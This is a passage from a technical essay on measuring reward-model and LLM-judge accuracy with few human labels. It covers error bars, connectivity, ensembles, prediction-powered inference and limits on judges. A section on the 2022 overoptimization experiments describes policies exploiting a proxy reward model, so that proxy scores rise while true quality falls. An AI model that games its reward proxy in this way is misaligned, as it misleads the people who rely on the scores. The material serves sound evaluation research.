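Suppose the team holds back another 60 pairs for testing, and the reward model gets 42 of them right, or 70%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/60) = 0.059

or about six percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. If the longer answer won 65% of these pairs too, the length rule gets 39 right, only three fewer than the model. Say the two disagree on 15 pairs, and the model is right on nine of those. A coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

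The team would need about 525 test pairs to reduce the standard error to two points. Without collecting more pairs, they could divide the existing 260 into five groups and train five models, each on four of the groups, then test each model on the remaining group. Every pair then serves as a test pair, and the standard error falls to about three points. The result describes models trained on 208 pairs, not the final one trained on 260, but the difference should be small.

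The team should also check accuracy separately on the 91 or so pairs in which the shorter answer won. A model that has learned only to prefer longer answers will get nearly all of these wrong. The standard error of accuracy on 91 pairs is about five percentage points, which is too large to rank two decent models but small enough to detect a model that relies only on length.

### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

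Human judgments cost too much for anyone to train hundreds of reward models on different amounts of data and check each one against people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with another reward model:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters acted as the "gold" judge, and its scores counted as true quality.
2. A language model answered a wide range of instructions, and the gold judge picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
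3. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different numbers of these pairs, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
4. They used the proxies for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the proxy score rose.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from guessing. Collecting more data helped much more than repeating the same data. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

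As the researchers chose from more candidate answers, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it was a sentence about tornadoes full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic (the gold score later recovered on this one), but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve.

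To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection or training had moved the system's answers from where they started. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The change in gold score was

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

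reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The researchers chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The next table applies the formula to two invented reward models, both with α = 1:

| Answers sampled (n) | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.5 |
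|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

The weaker model performs best with about six answers. By 150, where the stronger model peaks, the weaker one has lost its whole gain. In the experiments, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the proxy's size.

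Reinforcement learning moved the system much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave more similar results, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A larger answering model gained less from optimization against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Penalizing the system for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

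These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were GPT-3 variants and most of the proxies were tiny by current standards. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not be general either. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to pass it, which contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, where the researchers worked. Human labels would probably have raised the threshold, because two experts disagree on about a fifth of long answers, while the gold judge's labels were always consistent. A specialist team that trained a reward model of that period on 300 comparisons would have learned almost nothing from them.

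### A newer estimate of what more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n at which the gold score peaked. The height of that peak followed

peak gain = a + b√(ln M)

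where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation between ten reward models. A straight line in M explained 57%. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square root matters less than the general shape, in which each tenfold increase in data adds a bit less than the one before. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

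The curve fit closely from 600 comparisons upward, which suggests that the 2,000 threshold was specific to the older setup. If the curve also holds below 600, the first expert comparisons would be the most valuable. Going from 200 comparisons to 2,000 would add 0.46b, compared with 0.39b for going from 2,000 to 20,000.

However, every question in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the 600 comparisons covered just two questions. A specialist team would more likely have one or two comparisons on each of several hundred questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is better or worse. The peaks are also a best case, because Aouad and colleagues found them using the gold score for every answer. A team without a gold judge has to guess when to stop. According to the paper's theory, the KL divergence a dataset can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant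 comparisons, so n should stay small when there are only a few hundred.

### Which answers the comparisons connect

A reward model's reliability depends on which answers are compared, as well as on the number of comparisons. Suppose experts compare textbook answers about jellyfish with each other, and chatbot answers with each other, but never a textbook answer with a chatbot answer. Adding five points to every chatbot answer's score would not change the loss, so the gap in scores between the two kinds is as arbitrary as a question's constant. An evaluator who uses the model to compare a chatbot with a textbook will be relying on that gap.

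Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turned this idea into a quantity called connectivity. Take any two scoring rules, f and g, that the reward model could learn. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g among the answers to be scored)

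with the variance taken within each question. If two rules agree on every training pair but differ on the answers to be scored, as in the jellyfish case, the top line is zero and so is connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in the learned score gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity. Whether an error reverses a verdict also depends on the margin, the true gap between the two scores, because a wide gap can absorb a larger error.

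In simulations with 16 items and a known scoring rule, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Wider margins helped most when there were few comparisons. The researchers then trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback questions, with another reward model supplying the correct verdicts:

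| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, while the test covers general requests. They had wider margins than SHP's Reddit votes but much lower connectivity, and they produced less accurate models. But SHP, which had the highest connectivity, did not produce the most accurate model. The best training data came from the same source as the test. With four datasets and two explanatory factors, almost any ranking would be easy to explain, so the theory and simulations are stronger evidence than this table.

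Connectivity depends on which answers the experts compare, not on which ones they prefer, so a specialist team could calculate it before paying for any judgments. Pukdee and colleagues consider it an open problem how best to raise connectivity in practice, but an obvious start is to pair answers from all the systems the reward model will score, including pairs from different systems. They also warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when one answer is an edited copy of the other, which is a common way to make extra pairs with little effort.

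### Starting from millions of forum votes

Another approach is to teach the model about preferences in general before it sees any expert comparisons. WorldPM does this with votes from Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them and tracked three kinds of test:

- On answers with planted errors, or that were well written but off-topic, every model kept improving with more data.
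- On questions with a checkable result, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve on any test.
- On matters of preference, no model improved steadily. These tests used votes by chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness.

The third result is the most relevant to long-form answers. The researchers suspect that differing style preferences caused it, since WorldPM relied less on length as training went on while some of the judges still liked longer answers. Style can't be the whole explanation, because more training data still brought no improvement after they adjusted for length and formatting, although the largest model did then beat the middle one on most of these tests.

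The forum training was more useful as a starting point for further training. The next table shows results for the 72-billion-parameter model after further training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without the forum training first. The last column shows results for a model trained on 800,000 comparisons without the forum training.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | Forum votes, then 7,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
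|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by chatbot users | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Well-written but faulty answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% |

The forum votes closed more than half of the gap to the larger dataset in predicting user votes, but the gain was only two points. The gains in spotting faulty answers and in mathematics were over six points. A specialist team could therefore expect more help in recognizing wrong or irrelevant answers than in predicting which of two sound explanations its experts would prefer.

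The votes don't have to cover the team's subject well. In a smaller test, a model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange predicted chatbot users' votes as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). The benefit was generally larger for smaller sets of comparisons, so it may be larger still for 300, but the smallest set Wang and colleagues used for further training had 7,000.

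### Training a model to write its verdict

A generative reward model starts with an advantage, because the language model can already discuss the merits of an answer before it sees any comparisons. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, describe a way to train one on 3,000 comparisons:

1. They first train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write out its reasoning.
2. The model judges each training pair several times, with different prompts and random settings, without knowing which answer won.
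3. Each verdict counts as right or wrong according to the original label, and as strong or weak according to how confidently the model wrote it.
4. Every right verdict is paired with every wrong one, so two right and three wrong verdicts make six training examples.
5. The model trains on these examples with a weighted form of DPO, which gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in strength.

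GFRIEND was right on 83% of 500 test comparisons from a medical dataset after training on 3,000. A scalar model trained on the same comparisons scored 68%, and the Llama model without this training scored 51%.

The comparison with the scalar model is doubtful because that model scored 47% and 44% on two general benchmarks. These scores are worse than chance, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. In a separate test, GFRIEND scored 83.9%, but only 67.9% without the repeated sampling and 66.2% without the weighting, so, oddly, neither part seems to help without the other. Zhao and colleagues also do not explain how the medical answers were labelled as accepted or rejected, so the labels may not reflect doctors' preferences.

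Sampling more verdicts also adds no new expert opinion, so a team with 300 comparisons still has only 300 expert choices. If an expert picked the wrong answer, all six training examples made from that comparison repeat the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, using only a prompt and no training. It scored 81% on the medical pairs, compared with 83% for GFRIEND, a difference too small to separate them on 500 pairs. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so a team with a few hundred comparisons should probably try one of them as a judge first and use the comparisons to check it. Because none of the comparisons would be needed for training, the team would have a few hundred test pairs instead of 60.

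### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are averaged. Part of each model's error comes from accidents of training, such as the random starting weights of the output head, and averaging reduces this part. It doesn't reduce any error that the members share. With k models,

error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / k

If half of the variance is shared, ten models remove only 45% of it.

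*Helping or Herding?* (2023) used one reward model for best-of-n selection and had others score the winning answers. Reward models built from the same pretrained language model also gave these answers high scores, while those built from separately pretrained models scored them significantly lower. Because models with a common origin overrated the same answers, an ensemble of them reduced the overrating but did not eliminate it. For a specialist team, two reward models from different families are likely to be a better check than five built from the same pretrained model. But if the longer answer won 65% of the training pairs, models from any family may learn to favor longer answers, and their agreement will not show whether that preference is right.

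*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compares averaging two reward models with training them together so that each selects the other's training data. In each batch, each model passes on the pairs whose labels it predicts best and drops the rest, usually 20% to 30%, on the theory that labels it predicts poorly are often mistakes. Both models also train on easy pairs before hard ones. On RewardBench, a single 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.5, the average of two independently trained models scored 68.8, and the two models trained together scored 76.4 and 77.6 individually. When the researchers deliberately reversed 40% of the labels, the method scored 74.4, compared with 64.4 for a single model.

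They used large datasets, and dropping surprising pairs is riskier with a small one. In the example with 200 comparisons, the most surprising pairs for a model that has learned the length rule will be the 70 in which the shorter answer won. Dropping 40 of those from both models' training data would remove comparisons that could have corrected the rule. The longer answer would then win 130 of the remaining 160 pairs, and the best-fitting length bonus would rise from 0.62 points to ln(130/30), or 1.47. With so few pairs, it is safer to have a second expert judge the surprising ones. At seven minutes each, 40 pairs would take less than five hours.

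## Comparing systems on few questions

A comparison of two systems on few questions can be wrong because of chance or because the reward model is biased. Adding questions reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to bias.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 55% of all the questions users might ask, and an evaluator collects human verdicts on a random 100 of them. The standard error of the measured win rate is

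√(0.55 × 0.45/100) = 0.050

or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, a range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value, extends about two standard errors either way. If the sample gives exactly 55%, the interval runs from 45% to 65%, and B may still be the better system.

Power is the chance that a comparison detects a real difference. With a true win rate of 55%, 100 questions produce an interval that lies wholly above 50% only about 17% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the number of questions needed:

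n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. One verdict has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, and the difference from an even contest is 0.05, so n is about 780. At the ten minutes per comparison that WebGPT's annotators needed, that is 130 hours of work. The number rises steeply as the contest gets closer:

| True win rate | Questions needed |
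|---|---|
| 70% | 40 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

### What the reward model's errors do to a win rate

A reward model can score 780 pairs of answers in minutes, but its verdicts differ from people's. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for how a judge's errors distort a measured failure rate, and it applies equally to win rates. Let a be the share of questions on which the reward model prefers A among those where people prefer A, and b the share on which it prefers A among those where people prefer B. Then

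measured win rate = b + (a − b) × true win rate

Suppose a reward model picks system A on 80% of the questions where people prefer A and on 40% of those where people prefer B, perhaps because A writes longer answers and the model has a length bias. If people prefer A on 45% of questions, the measured win rate for A is 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.45, or 58%, so the reward model favors A even though people prefer B. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is half a point, and the interval of 57% to 59% excludes the true 45% more firmly than a small sample's would. With enough questions, this reward model will favor A whenever A's true win rate is above 25%.

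The reward model's pairwise accuracy is 69%, which is good for a test against human labels. Another reward model with the same accuracy, but equally likely to err in either direction, would produce a result of 48% and the right winner. Accuracy therefore puts only a loose limit on bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still overstate or understate a system's score by ten points. In the worst case, it can reverse the order of two systems that are up to 20 points apart.

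Inverting the formula removes the bias and gives a win rate of (0.58 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.45. But the evaluator has to estimate a and b from human verdicts, and dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error by 2.5. With 100 human verdicts, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 11 points, however many questions the reward model scores. A win rate calculated directly from the same 100 verdicts, without the reward model, has a standard error of five points.

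Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a statistical test. With these error rates, if A truly won half the time, its measured win rate would be 60%, so the test starts from a threshold of 60% instead of 50%. It then adds a margin for the uncertainty in a and b, which raises the threshold to about 67% with 100 human verdicts. The method helps only when the judge is good enough, and they derive the condition for this. They accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference, described below, in exchange for a method that shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

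### Getting more from the same questions

An evaluator who compares average scores should calculate the standard error from the score differences on each question. The variance of the average difference is

(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × covariance) / n

Suppose two systems answer the same questions, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, since each question's arbitrary constant raises or lowers both systems' scores together. With 100 questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.13 if the evaluator calculates it from the per-question differences, and 0.28 if the evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated. The second method would need five times as many questions to be as precise.

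The benefit of comparing systems on the same texts depends on the material. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used human ratings of translations from six datasets. Comparing systems on different texts instead increased the variance by 16% on average in one dataset and by 181% in another.

Miller also calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two systems whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.

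Some of the noise comes from the systems, which may write a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. When questions are scarce, an evaluator can sample several answers to each and average their scores, which takes little extra effort with a reward model. In Miller's example, answers pass or fail, and the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, four answers to each of 100 questions don't count as 400 independent results.

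Related questions cause a similar problem. If a team writes five questions about each of 20 documents, a system that misreads one document may get all five of its questions wrong. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions rather than individual ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error for one of Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34.

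### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve. In a small sample the curve may fit badly, and the standard error is estimated from the same few results. If one system wins all 20 questions, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

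Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated test results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

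They recommend two replacements for a single success rate or win rate. The Wilson interval contains every possible win rate w that is compatible with the measured rate p, using the standard error that w itself would produce:

|p − w| ≤ 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all win rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After k wins in n questions, the win rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

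| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wins in 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 18 wins in 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 55 wins in 100 | 45% to 65% | 45% to 64% | 45% to 64% |

The choice of interval hardly matters when two closely matched systems are compared on 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates in their simulations evenly from 0 to 100%, so they included many lopsided cases, where the usual interval performs worst.

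Another kind of comparison marks each answer separately as pass or fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for this case too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it against many others on samples of under 100 and preferred an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. To compare systems A and B, this formula adds one imaginary question that only A passes and one that only B passes. Suppose that on 40 questions only A passes ten, only B passes three, and the two systems get the same result on the rest. The usual interval for A's lead runs from 1 to 34 percentage points. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1 to 34, which includes zero, so A's lead is no longer statistically significant.

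Comparing many systems makes false findings more likely. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small language model on random sets of 20 questions, drawn from 120 with known answers. In 43% of the sets, the prompt with the highest score was not the best of the eight. Intervals wide enough to account for all 28 pairs of prompts ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the sets. With 80 questions per set, they ruled it out in 97%.

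### Prediction-powered inference

A correctly computed confidence interval around a biased win rate is still centered on the wrong value. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to correct this kind of bias with a small number of human labels. Suppose the reward model from the earlier example compares A and B on 1,000 questions. People also judge the two systems' answers to 100 other questions, drawn at random from the same source, and the reward model scores those answers too.

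1. Average the reward model's verdicts on the large set. It prefers A on 58% of the 1,000 questions.
2. Measure the gap on the small set. People prefer A on 47 of the 100 questions and the reward model on 60, so the gap is −13 points.
3. Add the two. The corrected win rate is 58 − 13, or 45%.

Write h for the human verdict on a question, with 1 for A and 0 for B, and f for the reward model's verdict. With N questions in the large set and n in the small one,

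estimate = average of f over N + average of (h − f) over n

On average, the first part equals the reward model's win rate, and the second equals the human win rate minus the reward model's. Adding them cancels the reward model's rate, so the estimate equals the human win rate on average, however biased the reward model is. The evaluator doesn't need to know what causes the bias.

The estimate still has sampling error. Its variance is

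Var(f)/N + Var(h − f)/n

The first term is small when N is large, but the second is small only if the reward model's verdicts closely match people's on individual questions. In this example they don't, and Var(h − f) is 0.293, higher than the 0.2475 variance of the human verdicts alone. The corrected win rate therefore has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with five points when using only the human verdicts.

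A later version of the method solves this with a weight, λ:

estimate = average of h over n + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the human judgments. The term in brackets indicates whether the human-judged questions happened to favor A. The reward model preferred A on 60% of those questions but on only 58% of the large set, so the 47% figure from human judges is probably a little high as well. The weight λ determines how much of that two-point difference to subtract.

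When N is much larger than n, the variance is approximately

[Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

This is lowest at λ = Cov(h, f)/Var(f), where it equals

Var(h) × (1 − ρ²) / n

and ρ is the correlation between h and f. In the example ρ is 0.40. Allowing for the limited size of the large set, the best λ is 0.37, the estimate is 46.3% and the standard error is 4.6 points. The 100 human verdicts are now worth about 117.

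### How many human judgements it saves

With human verdicts alone, the variance is Var(h)/n. Prediction-powered inference multiplies this by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the human verdicts, so it reaches the same precision with n(1 − ρ²) verdicts. A correlation of 0.5, for example, reduces the number of verdicts needed by a quarter.

For a close contest, and a reward model that errs about equally in both directions, the correlation is roughly twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. The last column applies the saving to the 780 verdicts needed to detect a 55% win rate, assuming a very large supply of questions for the reward model to score:

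| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Verdicts saved | Verdicts still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 750 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 660 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 590 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 500 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 280 |

Most measured accuracies against human choices between long answers are between 57% and 74%. A reward model in that range would reduce the number of human verdicts needed by 2% to 23%.

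Accuracy is a poorer guide to a judge's usefulness when one system is far ahead. Suppose people prefer A on 90% of questions, and a judge picks A at random 90% of the time. On average, the judge agrees with people on 82% of questions and gives A the correct win rate. But its choices are unrelated to people's preferences on individual questions, so the correlation is zero and using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

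An evaluator can raise the correlation by using the size of the score gap as well as its direction. Gao, Sicilia and Shi subtract system B's human rating from system A's on each text, do the same with the automatic scores, and correlate the two sets of differences. The human ratings and automatic scores can use different scales because λ adjusts for that. A negative correlation also helps, since λ can be negative.

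The squared correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems, ranks automatic metrics by how much human work each would save. This ranking differed substantially from rankings by system-level agreement. A reward model that ranks whole systems well may therefore save little human work.

Prediction-powered inference makes up for a shortage of human judgements, but it also needs plenty of questions. If a team has only 100 questions and people have judged 50 of them, a correlation of 0.5 between the reward model's scores and the human verdicts makes the estimate about as precise as one from 57 human verdicts alone. With an unlimited supply of questions, that figure would be 67. If people have judged all 100 questions, the reward model doesn't improve the estimate.

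### Tests in 2026

Gao, Sicilia and Shi treated each of their six translation datasets as a complete population, so they knew the true difference between any two systems. They repeatedly drew 800 texts with only automatic scores and 20 to 200 that also had human ratings. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals from prediction-powered inference contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. MetricX, a strong metric trained for translation, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, which matches words. The method should work the same way for long answers, but it may narrow the intervals less if automatic scores follow human preferences less closely there.

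Arawjo adapted nine standard statistical tests to the method and simulated judges with various biases. The corrected tests kept false positives near the intended 5%, while tests on the judges' raw scores often did not. On five-point ratings, tests on raw scores produced the most false positives when common measures of agreement between judge and humans were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. A likely reason is that even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

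One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses simulated data to show the effect of length bias. A developer adds style rules that make an assistant's feedback plainer and shorter. A judge that favors longer text then scores 60 pairs of outputs, rating each output out of 25. The rules actually improve the feedback by 1.5 points, but the judge's average score is 0.08 points lower with them. The developer then rates a random 15 of the pairs by hand. The judge's agreement with these ratings is a high 0.83, so it would have passed an ordinary check. Prediction-powered inference uses the same 15 pairs to estimate an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

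Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which each human label was worth 1.57 labels on average, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For win-or-lose verdicts in a close contest, those limits correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 82% and 72%. Most reward models tested on human choices between long answers fall below the 72% limit. The cost of human judgement does not justify leaving out the correction. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), replacing people altogether is appropriate only when little is at stake and the quality being judged is well defined.

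### The limit of twice the data

Dorner and colleagues' subtitle is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". They prove that a judge can at most double the value of a set of human labels under these conditions:

- Both the human label and the judge's verdict are yes-or-no.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.
- The labelled questions are a uniform random sample.
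- The estimate has to be right on average whatever the judge's errors, without assumptions about them.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers accurately. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the system. If it catches every wrong answer, all its mistakes are right answers that it rejects, so half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation is 0.44, which makes the labels as useful as 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other mix of mistakes can raise the squared correlation above 0.5. They also prove that under these conditions no unbiased method does better than weighted prediction-powered inference.

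In a head-to-head comparison, success means that system A beats its opponent. With a reward model that is 68% accurate, the conditions hold if A wins 75% of the time but not if it wins 52%. Even then, in a close contest, a reward model that errs equally in both directions must be more than 85% accurate to more than double the value of the labels. That is higher than the rate at which two experts agree on long answers, which is about 80%.

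Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the labels were worth nearly twice their number for some chatbots, but never more than twice. On MMLU they were often worth much less, and were worth more than twice their number only when a leading model of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges would do better on the same answers, but the limit still applies whenever the system being tested is at least as good as the judge.

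A judge can exceed this limit if it is much more accurate than the evaluated system. If it makes half as many mistakes, it can at most quadruple the value of the labels. This can happen when judging is much easier than answering, or when there are enough data to train a specialised judge. A well-trained reward model might be accurate enough, but a team with 300 comparisons is unlikely to have one. It also helps somewhat if the judge expresses degrees of confidence. With graded verdicts, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the value of the labels for a model five points less accurate than itself, but still less than doubled it for a stronger model.

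Predictions that seem uninformative overall can still be useful on part of the data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case in which predictions rise with the true values in one half of the data and fall in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the ordinary method does not reduce the variance. Using the predictions only in the first half, for both labelled and unlabelled data, reduces it by up to 16% without adding bias. A reward model's scores might similarly agree with people's preferences on science questions and run opposite to them on history questions. However, identifying the questions on which the scores are reliable also requires human verdicts.

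### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about how often the judge is wrong. Making some assumption about its error rates can give a more precise estimate from few labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and automatic verdicts most likely. They restrict the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human-labelled data.

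In the running example, suppose that 45 of 100 human verdicts favor A and 55 favor B. The reward model prefers A on 36 of the 45 (80%) and on 22 of the 55 (40%). The method's standard setting limits each rate to the middle 75% of a Bayesian distribution, which is about 72% to 85% for the first rate and 33% to 48% for the second. These ranges narrow as more human labels are collected.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to 9% compared with prediction-powered inference. A version that estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. The tests used yes-or-no labels, and none involved preferences between long answers.

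If the assumed limits are wrong, they introduce a bias that extra data can't remove. Suppose an evaluator fixes the second error rate at 35% when it is really 40%, and relies on a very large number of reward-model verdicts. The measured win rate of 58% then implies a true rate of (0.58 − 0.35)/(0.80 − 0.35), or 51%, and A wrongly comes out ahead. Shen and colleagues' analysis shows that such assumptions can help in a small sample, where they reduce the variance by more than they add in bias, but do harm in a large one. Ranges are therefore safer than fixed values, although the analysis covers only fixed values.

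### When the human sample is too small or unrepresentative

When two systems are closely matched, a win rate estimated from 15 human verdicts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. A reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human verdicts reduces that to about 11, so the result will be inconclusive unless one system is far ahead. The same 15 verdicts must also be used to estimate λ and the standard error. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's simulations, the usual test for prediction-powered inference produced too many false positives with few labels.

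One proposal for small samples is a permutation test. If systems A and B are equally good, swapping their names on any question should make no difference, so the test swaps the names at random 1,000 times and counts how often chance produces a lead as large as the observed one. The test controlled false positives but was less likely to detect real differences. It also assumes question-by-question differences are spread symmetrically around their average. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per system, and the paper recommends at least 30.

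Perfect agreement between a judge and people can be misleading in a small sample. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4% chance of matching people on all 30 of 30 questions. If it does, the measured gap between its labels and theirs is zero, as is the variance of that gap, and prediction-powered inference treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels, one with a small error in each direction, and disclosing them.

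A larger sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. Suppose the reward model's 13-point bias comes entirely from the half of the questions on which A's answers are much longer, so that the bias on those questions is 26 points. If annotators who are short of time judge only questions with two short answers, they will find no gap between their verdicts and the reward model's, and the "corrected" win rate will stay at 58%. The interval won't reflect this error, because it is calculated on the assumption that the labelled questions are a random sample. The evaluator therefore has to draw the questions for labelling at random before anyone sees the answers, and annotators have to judge all of them, including those that take longer. If the evaluation uses scores rather than choices, annotators need to rate both systems' answers to each sampled question.

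The human verdicts used for the correction must also be kept out of the reward model's training data. A model trained on them will match them more often than it matches other verdicts, so the measured gap between model and human verdicts will be too small. The same happens if a developer adjusts an LLM judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the labelled sample. A specialist team with 260 expert comparisons would have to set some aside for the correction before training, and those must compare the two systems it wants to evaluate.

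## Why top-scoring answers are worse than their scores suggest

A random sample of human judgments can correct a reward model's average error on a system's ordinary answers. But with best-of-n selection, users see the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones the reward model is most likely to have overrated.

### The winner's curse

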